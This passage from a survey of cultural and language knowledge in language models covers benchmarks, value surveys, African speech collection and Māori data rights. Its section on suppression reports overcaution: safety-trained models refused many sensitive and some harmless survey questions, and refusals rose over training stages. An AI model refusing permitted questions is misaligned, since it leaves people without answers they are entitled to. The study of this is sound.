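Some models score low for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons before it answers, ran out of tokens before answering 60.5% of the multiple-choice prompts, and the team counted these blanks as errors. It got 97.0% of the prompts it did answer right. Poorly chosen questions can also distort results. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD, the everyday-life test that Sahu and colleagues used in their tagging experiment, asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

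### Expert markers and model judges

Open answers need markers who know the culture. To save their time, researchers often have another language model do the marking. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark 1,238 answers from the other seven models. It agreed closely with the linguist on language quality (weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on accuracy (below 0.12), where it was far too generous. Gemini could explain only 26% of the answers correctly itself, so it was badly placed to find mistakes in other models' explanations. The linguist was the only human marker, however, so some of the disagreement may come from that person's strictness.

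*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that gave its model judges much more help. It used 103 prompts from the company Perle AI, 70 about Egyptian Arabic and 33 about Iraqi Arabic. Native speakers wrote the prompts and marked three models' answers. An answer earned points for each thing it should contain and lost points for each error, so a score could be negative.

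One prompt asks what Iraqis call the 25,000-dinar and 10,000-dinar banknotes. The names mean "red" and "green", after the notes' colours. Meta's model Muse Spark instead gave a word that means 250 dinars and wrongly attributed the names to inflation after 2003, among other errors. It earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26, for a score of −70%.

The table gives each model's average score as a percentage of the available points.

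| Model | Iraqi, culture | Iraqi, language | Egyptian, culture | Egyptian, language | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 32.5 | 66.8 | 95.2 | 62.3 |
| Muse Spark | −23.2 | −22.7 | 64.1 | 72.8 | 38.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | −9.4 | −7.9 | 19.3 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

These figures do not measure how much of Egyptian or Iraqi culture a model knows. The writers tried each draft prompt on a model and revised or dropped any it answered perfectly, which lowered all the scores. Penalties also add up in longer answers. Abdoli and colleagues say Muse Spark was the best of the three at finding the right dialect term and lost its points by elaborating. But their counts for the Iraqi prompts show 47 omissions by Muse Spark and 22 by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so elaboration can't explain all the lost points.

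The large difference in scores between the two dialects is also uncertain, because the Egyptian markers were more lenient. Markers recorded cultural misattributions, such as a term from the wrong dialect, about 117 times as often per answer for Iraqi prompts as for Egyptian ones. The ratio was only 1.7 for invented facts, which even a lenient marker would find hard to excuse. Models may well know less about Iraq, but much of the difference probably comes from the marking.

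Five models then marked the same answers. GPT-5.4's marks were closest to the experts', with an average difference of 10.2 percentage points. The other four gave marks that were too high on average, by between 2.0 and 6.6 points, and all five were less accurate on cultural prompts than on linguistic ones. The test makes model judges look better than they would be on their own, because the marking scheme for each answer already listed the specific errors that an expert had found in it, and the judges only had to confirm them. Without an expert, a judge would have to detect, for example, that a word for 250 dinars was the wrong name for a banknote.

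These results don't show whether newer models are closing the gap. The Igbo and Arabic tests used different questions and marking schemes, so the scores of 26% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be compared to measure progress. Developers have also released newer models since. Measuring progress requires testing successive models on the same questions.

### How varied the answers are

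In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) measured the epistemic diversity of 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Epistemic diversity is the number of different claims about the world a model makes when asked about a topic in different ways. The 155 topics included general ones, such as democracy, and important people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded English requests on each topic, once from memory and once with web pages to read. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped those that meant the same thing.

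A simple count of the groups would treat a claim that a model makes once in a thousand answers the same as one it makes every time. The team therefore used Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists apply to species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of all claims that fall in group *i*. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The exponential converts the entropy back into a number of claims.

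Suppose two models make the same four claims about a tree: where it grows, how tall it gets, what its timber is good for and which illness its bark treats. The first model makes each claim 25% of the time, so its entropy is ln 4, or 1.386, and its diversity is 4. The second makes the timber claim 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so its entropy is 0.588 and its diversity is 1.8. The second model is therefore less varied than one that makes just two claims equally often, even though it sometimes mentions the bark remedy.

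Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, had the highest average at 2,621, but a baseline of up to 40 top Google results per topic scored 3,110, about 19% more. The true gap is probably wider, since the baseline used so few pages. The upward trend is still some reassurance for people who fear knowledge collapse, a gradual narrowing of what people know as they come to rely on language models.

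Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 when they answered from memory. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves. Mistakes could also produce this pattern, because the measure does not account for whether a claim is true. A small model that invents a different birthplace for a politician in each answer would score as more diverse than a large model that gives the right one every time.

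Retrieval raised diversity by an average of 657 points, from a base of about 940. Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than others, and the gain was larger where the search results were more varied (correlation of 0.73). The team ran its searches from the United States, so a search from Ethiopia might have produced a different ranking.

The team also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia for topics from eight countries. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the one in the local language, and the reverse was true for none. This fits the idea that models learn about a country mostly from what people write about it in English. However, the team required each topic's English Wikipedia article to meet a minimum standard of quality but set no such standard for the local article. A long English page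 contains more claims to match than a short Hindi one, even if a model has learned equally well from both. The prompts were also all in English, and Gemini's results in Igbo show that a model can contain knowledge that it doesn't output in English.

### Regional models and local values

Several countries have begun to build models for their own languages. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models fit the local culture. They compared six Indic models, trained on Indian languages for Indian users, with six global models. Most had between 7 and 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The exception was GPT-4o, a much larger global model that OpenAI has since replaced.

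To test the models' values, the researchers first used ten questions from the World Values Survey, which place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. With the standard wording, the average American was closer to the average Indian on this map than any Indic model was.

The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The researchers scored how similar a model's spread of answers was to each country's, subtracted the American score from the Indian one, and divided by the largest difference possible on that question. If the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.6, the largest possible difference is 0.4. A model with a similarity of 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States then scores −0.1 divided by 0.4, or −0.25, which is a quarter of the way towards the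 American side. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indic model, scored about −0.22, and no model leaned significantly towards India. Putting the questions in Hindi or telling the model to answer as an average Indian made little difference.

A model can lean towards American opinion without closely matching it. When the survey asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave that answer 98% of the time, which is closer to the American figure but far more one-sided than either public's responses.

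Both measures also treat each country as a single population, so two groups with opposite views can average out to a position that neither holds. A model that matched India's average exactly could still misrepresent young people or people in a particular state, and these tests would not detect it.

For everyday practices, the team used 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States. Four of the Indic models are known to have been built from the global models, so their scores can be compared before and after the extra training.

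| Starting model | Indic model | Indian questions, before → after | US questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Three of the four models got worse on Indian questions. Agarwal and colleagues report all four changes as statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times and counted every answer separately. Repeating the same questions does not test a wider range of knowledge about India. Each of the 46 questions is worth about two percentage points, so Sarvam-M's drop amounts to a single question, and only Gajendra's drop is large. The results do rule out the big improvement on these questions that the models' developers would have hoped for.

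Sarvam-M fell from 61% to 35% on the Indian questions in an etiquette test that named only the country. For example, it accepted that a guest in India could pass the salt with the left hand, which its starting model correctly marked as unacceptable.

This comparison comes closer to showing a cause than a single test score does. But developers often built the Indic models from versions of the global models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, while the researchers compared them with versions that had. The researchers also marked badly formatted answers as wrong. An Indic model could therefore score lower because of poor instruction training, even if it had lost no knowledge of India.

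Agarwal and colleagues blame the instruction data used to train the models Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra. It consists largely of English examples machine-translated into Hindi or other Indian languages, which add few new facts about India. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it.

### Absence and suppression

A model can fail to reflect a population's views because it never learned them (absence) or because later training taught it to decline the question (suppression). Adding more local text to the training data would help only with absence.

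Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models for suppression. They used 864 survey questions that people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa had answered, and classed 29 of them as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and the position of women. Fully post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. The difference was widest for ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, at 37.6 percentage points.

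Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a probability. When a model refused, the researchers took its probabilities for the permitted answers, such as the numbers 1 to 4, rescaled them to add up to 1 and used them to calculate a weighted average of the answers. They then compared this with the average answer in the survey. If people in a country average 3.0 on a four-point scale and the model averages 2.7, the difference of 0.3 is a tenth of the distance from 1 to 4, so the model scores 0.9.

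On the 29 sensitive questions, these hidden answers when models refused were on average slightly closer to public opinion than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 compared with 0.690. The difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Part of it may come from comparing averages, which can be fractional, with answers that must be whole numbers. When Zahraei and colleagues used probabilities for both kinds of answer and compared refusals with answers to the same question, the gap was 0.025, with a 2.5% probability of arising by chance.

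Results from successive stages of training also suggest suppression. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after training on example answers, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after the final stage. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.599 to 0.670, then stayed about the same at 0.667. This pattern could also appear if the model learned to refuse questions it would get wrong. But in the smaller version of Olmo 3, accuracy on the questions that the model answered at every stage also rose between pretraining and preference training.

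The main result did not hold on a wider set of questions. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, and the top quarter, 222 questions, included all 29 original ones. The average gap across the 222 was zero. Since the original 29 had a positive average gap, the other 193 must have had a very slightly negative one. A second measure, which compares the whole spread of answers with the survey, still favoured the hidden answers on the 222 questions, but by less than half as much as on the 29.

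Zahraei and colleagues conclude that suppression is limited to the few topics that safety training directly targets. They may be right, but they picked the 29 questions themselves and offered this explanation after a result had not carried over. The evidence would be much stronger if the gap appeared in a new set of questions on the same topics, chosen in advance.

The measurements are also noisy. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed one model's score by an average of 0.147 per question, about six times the size of the gap, so no individual question can show suppression. Human reviewers found that 27% of a sample of supposed refusals contained an answer, although leaving out the doubtful cases made the gap slightly larger. For most models, the hidden answers were only a little closer to the views of the country in the question than to those of other countries in the region. The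 withheld information may have been a general picture of opinion in the region, with little about how, for example, Libya differs from Lebanon.

GPT-5 was an exception. It refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, and it scored 0.756 on the sensitive ones when the researchers asked how an average citizen would respond. A model can therefore go through safety training and still report what people in these countries think. A survey score can't settle whether the model should adopt those views when it gives advice, because that is a question about values.

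Prompts in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered scores by an average of 0.050 compared with English, whereas Gemini did better in Igbo. In Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. The surveys, however, show real differences between these countries. A company that switched its service from English to Arabic could treat Moroccans and Iraqis as more alike than before.

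### Effects on what people write

The tests described so far measure models by themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured how using a model affects people. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned some of each group to receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

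GPT-4o often suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. With its help, Indian participants wrote more like Americans, in both what they wrote about and how they described it. Some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Participants were assigned at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the suggestions caused the change. The suggestions also made essays from the same country more alike, so part of the shift may have been towards GPT-4o's own style, which both groups would pick up.

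Indian participants relied on the suggestions more. On average, 53% of the text in their essays came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for Americans. Indians took 35% less time with suggestions and Americans 30% less, but the difference between the two reductions was not significant. The paper also concludes that Americans gained more in speed, but they did so only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions a person had accepted, which lowers the result for anyone who accepts a lot of them.

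Most participants were graduates and all used an English-language recruitment site, so they were probably more familiar with American culture than most Indians. People who know less about it might accept fewer suggestions about pizza or find it harder to notice when a description of Diwali sounds foreign.

To test whether a model built for India would do better, *Fluent but Foreign* repeated the writing tasks with Indian participants and added Sarvam-M. It scored how close the assisted essays were in meaning and style to essays that Indians had written unaided. The average was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M, a very small improvement. The group without suggestions had 24 people and the GPT-4o group had 36, the same numbers of Indians as in the earlier experiment. If these were the same people, the Sarvam-M users joined later and participants were not randomly assigned to the two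 models.

For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. The model usually suggested Diwali for the festival, but when one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue, as if for the Fourth of July.

The researchers then told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user, and all its first suggestions became Indian. It must already have learned the names of Indian dishes and celebrities, and had been suggesting pizza by default. But the instruction hardly changed its descriptions. Sarvam-M still wrote of "spices that tell a story", and the essays came no closer to what the Indian participants wrote unaided.

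## Field reports on collecting text, speech and instructions with communities

Some teams have tried to fill these gaps by working with people who speak the languages. They collected web pages, recorded speech, or asked volunteers to write questions and answers for developers to use in post-training. Their reports describe how many people took part, how much they produced and sometimes what it cost. What the teams asked people for also matters, because a project can record thousands of hours of a language and still gather little that only its speakers know.

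### Finding African-language pages on the web

AfirkaLLM is a project at the University of Pretoria that builds datasets and models for 40 African languages. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a post by the project team, reports that 0.057% of Common Crawl pages are in African languages. The archive recognises only 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

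The team began by giving Common Crawl's crawler new starting addresses, called seeds. A site that nobody links to stays out of the archive until someone supplies its address. In the AfirkaLLM campaign, 85 contributors in 19 countries collected 700 seeds in 34 languages. The team credits the campaign with adding 343,000 African-language pages to Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl, about 490 per seed. Compared with the previous crawl, the number of pages grew by 160% for Luganda and 279% for Setswana.

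Some of this growth may have other causes, because Common Crawl runs its own appeal for web addresses and what it fetches varies between crawls. The added African-language pages were only about 1% of the 28.75 million pages that the crawl collected from the 15,561 domains the team counted. Many of the rest were probably in English, French or Arabic, which are common on African sites.

The team's software then shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl. It kept a page only if two labelling tools, AfroLID and GlotLID, gave it the same language label. That left 109,062 pages, or 12% of the shortlist.

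Some of the other 88% must have been in other languages, but a rule that requires both tools to agree also drops every Setswana page that only one of them recognises. If each tool recognised 70% of the real Setswana pages and their mistakes were unrelated, the rule would keep only 49%. AfroLID had the lowest score of the eight tools in the CommonLID test of real web text, and GlotLID tends to pick out religious writing, so pages on everyday subjects may have been the most likely to be dropped. Speakers could measure the loss by reading a few hundred rejected pages, but the team reports no such check. The rule does help to keep out wrongly labelled pages, because a page in another language gets through only if both tools make the same mistake.

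Most of the project's text came from existing open collections, such as Wikipedia and the multilingual web corpus FineWeb-2. The combined pool had about 26.6 million documents. The team removed roughly 9 million that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates, which left 16.5 million documents containing 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. The 109,062 confirmed pages equal less than 1% of that number of documents.

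Afrikaans and Kiswahili account for about half of the corpus's tokens, and five languages account for two-thirds. Another 173 languages have less than a million tokens each and together make up a tenth of one percent of the corpus. They average about 108,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a book. Of these, 86 have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, the length of a long article. A developer could truthfully say that the corpus covers 256 languages, even though most of them have too little text for a model to learn much.

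The campaign asked people for web addresses, so it could gather only knowledge that others had already published online. The team counted the seeds by language but not by subject, so the counts don't show whether the new Setswana pages describe local farming or translate international news. For languages with only a few thousand tokens, there may be little more to find online, in which case someone will have to write or record new material.

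### From a recording to training text

A language model learns from text, so spoken knowledge has to be recorded and transcribed first. African Next Voices, the largest recent effort in Africa, works in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with money from the Gates Foundation and Meta (The Conversation, *African languages for AI*, 2025). *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes its South African recordings, and *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan ones. Meta took a different approach in *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) and paid for a small amount of speech in hundreds of languages.

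| Collection | Languages | Total hours | Hours per language | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso | 7 | about 3,000 | 250 to 500 | about 2,350 |
| AfriVoices-KE | 5 | 3,005 | 500 to 750 | 4,677 |
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus | 348 | 3,350 | about 10 | target of 10 per language |

In scripted recording, a person reads a sentence from a screen, and that sentence serves as the transcript. In unscripted recording, the person answers a question or talks about a picture, and someone has to transcribe the recording afterwards. Unscripted speech is closer to how people talk because it includes false starts and borrowed words. It made up 78% of the Kenyan collection.

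The Kenyan team recruited contributors through local mobilisers, often respected community figures, who invited enough people of each sex, age group and place to meet the team's targets. Contributors opened an app on their phones, chose a prompt and spoke for up to 90 seconds. The app checked background noise, and reviewers listened to each recording. Native speakers then typed out the accepted unscripted speech word for word, marking long pauses, unclear passages and words from other languages. A second person checked each transcript.

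The app crashed often at first, used a lot of data and did not run reliably on older, cheaper phones. Some people didn't want to give their identity and phone numbers, and many expected cash as soon as they finished. Reviewers rejected 1.5% to 5% of scripted recordings and 6% to 17% of unscripted ones, almost always because of poor sound quality.

Speakers earned about $16 for each accepted hour of recording, but probably spent two to three hours producing it. In pilot trials, an hour of raw recording held about 350 read sentences, while an accepted hour needed 800 to 1,000.

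Transcribers earned $38 an hour and the people who reviewed their work earned $27. If these are rates per hour of audio, which Wanzare and colleagues do not specify, an hour of transcribed unscripted speech cost about $81 in pay, a fifth of which went to the speaker. At those rates, paying speakers for all 3,005 hours cost about $48,000, and transcribing every unscripted hour would cost about $150,000. These figures exclude staff, travel, software and the checking of recordings. The high cost of transcription may help explain why the team had transcribed only 60% of the unscripted speech in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, when it described the collection.

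### What recording and transcription leave out

These projects collected speech mainly to train speech recognisers, programs that turn recordings into text. A recogniser learns best from one clear voice. The quality rules for the Omnilingual corpus therefore counted a second voice, singing, birdsong, a crowing rooster or strong wind in the background as a critical error. The Kenyan team rejected recordings with several speakers, and 9.4% of its rejections were for slow speech or too many pauses.

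Such rules would exclude much traditional teaching. A storyteller may pause for effect or expect the audience to answer, and a healer may explain a plant while standing next to it in a noisy forest. A team that wanted this material could keep the rejected recordings and note why each one failed, so that others could use them for other purposes.

Transcripts of accepted recordings lose information too. The Omnilingual transcribers added tags for laughter, hesitation and noise, but these tags don't record gesture or tone of voice. If a healer holds up a leaf and says "boil this one", a reader of the transcript can't tell which plant it was.

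Often someone other than the speaker wrote the transcript. Keren and colleagues explain that some fluent speakers are uncomfortable writing their language or have no device that supports its script. Sometimes typists transcribed on site, and sometimes people typed up handwritten notes elsewhere. The most common critical fault was a transcript that did not match its recording, followed by incomplete or summarised transcripts. Incomplete and summarised transcripts are especially bad for excluded knowledge, because a summary may keep the name of an illness but drop the dose of its remedy.

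The Omnilingual team also asked a second group of speakers to check samples from 206 languages, and found wrong language codes in 20 of them. Labels can therefore be wrong even when a project commissions speech directly from native speakers. The team left out languages without an established writing system.

Dialects can be left out of a dataset when a team chooses what to record. In Kenya, the team favoured the varieties common in formal media, such as the Dholuo of Luo radio stations, because more people understand them. All the Somali recordings were in one dialect, and Samburu speech made up only 3% of the Maasai data. The missing words may be ordinary. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, point out that Kannada speakers in Bengaluru, India, call money *duddu*, while those in Dharwad call it *rokka*. They add that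 most training text is in the formal variety of a language, which can differ a lot from everyday speech.

Older people were largely missing from the Kenyan and South African data. The Kenyan plan called for at least 15% of contributors to come from each of five age bands, so at least 45% would have been 40 or over. Among contributors whose age the team recorded, only about 9% were over 40. About 64% of all the Kenyan contributors had a college or university education, and 2.6% had attended only primary school. In the South African data, people aged 60 and over recorded less than 0.4% of the clips, and none in Sesotho, Setswana or isiNdebele. In the Italian villages described earlier, the oldest residents were the last to use the old plant names, so a collection with so few older contributors would probably have missed those names.

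### Using recognisers on archives and radio

Once a speech recogniser works in a language, it can transcribe existing recordings. Keren and colleagues mention oral archives of material from folktales to political speeches, which people cannot search because nobody has typed them out. Community radio recordings could be another source. Automatic transcription would save most of the $65 an hour that typing and review would cost at the Kenyan rates.

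The accuracy may not be good enough yet. The usual measure is the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number in the correct transcript. The largest Omnilingual model averaged 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours of training speech and 18.0% for those with less than 10. If errors fell at random, a rate of 18% would put at least one error in about 80% of eight-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower for common words, but it may not be for rare plant names, which seldom appear in training speech.

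Good average scores can also come from easy recordings. One version of the system had an error rate of 2.9% on MMS-Lab, a test set from a mostly religious collection with a few speakers per language, and 20.3% on the newly commissioned spontaneous speech. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different languages, but old archive tapes and radio phone-ins are probably more like the spontaneous speech.

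The Omnilingual team also built a version that can attempt to transcribe a new language when given a few recordings with transcripts. With ten examples, it made errors in 14.4% of characters in 32 languages that the team had left out of its training, compared with 26.3% for the better of two systems given no examples. A community could use it to draft transcripts for a speaker to correct.

### What speakers talked about

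The scripted part of a speech collection adds little new knowledge. For Swivuriso, people read aloud existing text from a farming magazine, a government publication, Wikipedia, a lexical database and translated manuals for goat keepers.

Unscripted prompts leave speakers more room. Each South African language team wrote at least 2,000 of them directly in its own language. The organisers trained the teams to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" instead of just asking for the fruit, because the longer question brings out more varied language. About 9% of the published hours are on culture and society, and the rest cover subjects such as health, transport and telecommunications. In Kenya, nearly 1,000 of the 2,336 unscripted hours are about agriculture and food, and about 100 hours are improvised stories. The recordings about food and farming must include some knowledge that is hard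 to find in print, but a typical answer lasted about a minute, and many of the speakers were students.

The Omnilingual prompts were the most general, because the same pool of about 1,500 had to work all over the world. One prompt was whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. Speakers could stray from the prompt, and one who began by imagining life as a bird ended with a detailed account of how local birds nest. Under the Kenyan rules, transcribers were supposed to reject off-topic recordings, so they might have rejected this one.

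All three projects chose speakers for their language, age or location, not for what they knew. For the Huni Kuin plant inventory described earlier, by contrast, researchers went to herbalists and asked about particular plants. A speech project could do the same with a small part of its budget, for instance by recruiting ten beekeepers and letting an interviewer ask follow-up questions. It would collect fewer hours of recordings, and the speech in them would be less varied.

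### Instructions written by volunteers

Post-training needs examples of questions with good answers, and speakers of a language can write these directly. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which volunteers produced 204,114 such pairs in 65 languages. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, led the year-long project, and its website took contributions for eight months. In total, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They were unpaid, though organisers sent gifts to the most committed.

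Fewer people than that wrote the data. The 65 languages had 24.75 annotators each on average, or about 1,600 in total, but this total counts some people more than once because they worked in more than one language.

Volunteers could write a new pair, improve an existing one, or rate other people's work with a thumbs up or down. They earned two points for a new pair and up to three for an edit, and a public leaderboard showed their totals. The finished dataset has 138,844 new pairs, 43,641 edited versions of new pairs, and 21,629 corrected examples from older or machine-translated datasets. It keeps both the original and edited versions of a pair if they differ by at least five characters, so it has closer to 160,000 distinct pairs.

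Reviewers approved of the new pairs about 81% of the time, against 50% for xP3, an older dataset that mostly puts existing material into fixed templates. But the reviewers were other volunteers in the same language, and some languages had very few volunteers. One person wrote and edited everything in Zulu, and another did so in Sindhi. In 12 languages, all the pairs were written by five or fewer people.

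Halfway through, the organisers introduced a quality score and encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became noticeably longer. Reviewers also tended to prefer longer pairs, but only weakly (correlation 0.27). The extra length could be more detail, about a festival for example, or just more words, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

The amount of data per language depended on who volunteered and stayed. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. A group of 35 people started strongly in Burmese but stopped when fighting spread in Myanmar. The average volunteer was active for five days. One contributor, with 3,684 entries in three languages, misunderstood the task and submitted pieces of text followed by their continuations, with no question.

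The Aya guidelines encouraged examples that represented the contributor's culture, literature, history and region, which came closer to requesting a tradition's knowledge than the speech prompts did. One Igbo pair explains the new yam festival. Telugu volunteers added as many poems as they could find in the Sathakam form, which schools teach but chatbots handled badly. Some people wrote with their grandparents. Other pairs contain questions such as what the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia is or, in Tamil, what artificial intelligence is. This mixture fits the finding by Sahu and colleagues that 68% of the dataset had cultural content, although their tags were often unreliable.

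A small group can also give a narrow view of a culture. Singh and colleagues warn that the French examples might cover the food and history of France and leave out Québec, Togo and Senegal. About 68% of registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

Volunteers wrote only 0.04% of the 513 million examples in the Aya Collection, which the project released in 2024. Nearly all the rest came from translating existing datasets or fitting them into templates. Volunteer writing was still the smaller source in 2026, when Sahu and colleagues used machine translation to produce 15 times as many multilingual training examples as the Aya volunteers had written. The volunteers' dataset remains useful as a comparison. The African speech projects still collect new material, but they pay for what they collect from speakers.

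### The 2026 LINGUA Africa grants

In May 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub, with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm, invited proposals for the LINGUA Africa programme. It offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and up to $400,000 in cloud computing credits, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications. Some will collect data, and others will build models or apply existing tools.

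If the Kenyan rates are per hour of audio, the largest grant would pay speakers, transcribers and reviewers for about 3,000 hours of unscripted speech, and the smallest for about 600. Projects would collect fewer hours in practice, because they also have to pay for staff and travel. The 26 grants total at most $6.5 million in cash. For comparison, the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a single commitment of about $5 million over 40 months for African language models and tools.

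The 26 projects funded by LINGUA Africa cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers in total, or around ten million each on average, according to *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026). Some of these languages may be small, but much of the money will probably go to large languages that still have little data.

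### Testing the collected data

Marivate and colleagues tested their recordings by training recognisers on them. They measured the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. A recogniser that adds enough extra words can have an error rate above 100%. OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had an error rate of 223% on Setswana before training on Swivuriso and 13% afterwards.

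Swivuriso's mix of scripted and unscripted speech seems to have helped. Whisper trained on Swivuriso got 24% of words wrong on other Swivuriso recordings and 29% on NCHLT, an older South African collection of read sentences. When trained on NCHLT, it had error rates of 14% on NCHLT and 71% on Swivuriso. A recogniser trained only on careful reading may therefore fail when people talk freely at home.

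The team also compared different amounts of data. For isiXhosa, the error rate fell from 39.6% with 50 hours to 26.1% with 150, but only to 24.2% with 250. For Tshivenda, it stopped improving after 150 hours. Each run went through its data once, so more hours also meant more training steps, which could explain some of the early gain. A funder who wants working recognisers might still do better to pay for 150 hours in each of several languages than for 500 in one. This would not apply to collecting knowledge, because the two-hundredth hour could contain the only account of a remedy.

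A better speech recogniser does not by itself add knowledge to a language model. At roughly 100 words a minute, 500 hours of speech comes to 3 million words. That is very little beside a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, but it is at least three times as much text as AfirkaLLM found for any of its 173 smallest languages. Training on that much text could meaningfully improve a model's command of such a language, and perhaps its answers about farming.

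The reports on the Kenyan recordings and the Aya Dataset show that large collections are possible, but they do not include tests of a language model trained on the new data. AfirkaLLM did go on to train models. Researchers could test whether recordings add knowledge as well as fluency by training two copies of one model, one with the transcripts and one without, and asking both about something a speaker explained, such as how the local birds nest.

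## Cases of community control over language data and traditional knowledge

The teams that collected the African speech recordings and the Aya Dataset wanted developers to use the data. Some communities set conditions on such use or refuse it, because inclusion in training data can also do harm.

### How inclusion can do harm

Communities reserve some knowledge, such as the bark recipe in the invented Ticuna example, for particular people. A chatbot usually can't judge whether a listener is ready for it, as a healer can. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), an article by the New Zealand Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, quotes a warning that merely collecting information about ceremonies or hunting may be intrusive and even harmful.

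Outsiders can also profit from a community's speech and give nothing back. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reported that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori, the Māori language. OpenAI released the model for free, so any company could build a paid Māori transcription service on it. Te Hiku Media's Papa Reo project asked who had given OpenAI the right to do this, in a post that Willison (2023) quotes.

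A community can't easily withdraw data once a developer has trained a model on it. In the Hugging Face discussion *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without te reo Māori. Another participant replied that only OpenAI had the audio, so nobody else could retrain the model. Māori made up 0.2% of the hours of training audio, but removing it properly would have meant retraining on the other 99.8%.

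The same participant suggested a workaround. Whisper predicts a language label before it transcribes, and whoever runs it can set the probability of the Māori label to zero so that the model never selects Māori as its output language. But the model's weights still contain whatever it learned from the 1,381 hours, and anyone with a copy can run it without this restriction.

### CARE, OCAP and open release

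Indigenous organisations have written principles for who should control such data. One set, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), comes from First Nations in Canada. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as asserting First Nations' control over data collection and over how others use the information. Possession is the most concrete of the four. A First Nation that keeps recordings on its own server can turn down a request for them, but if a university holds them, the First Nation depends on the university to refuse.

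The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, drawing partly on OCAP. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under CARE, a community should benefit from the use of its data and have authority over that use, and researchers are accountable for how they treat the people concerned.

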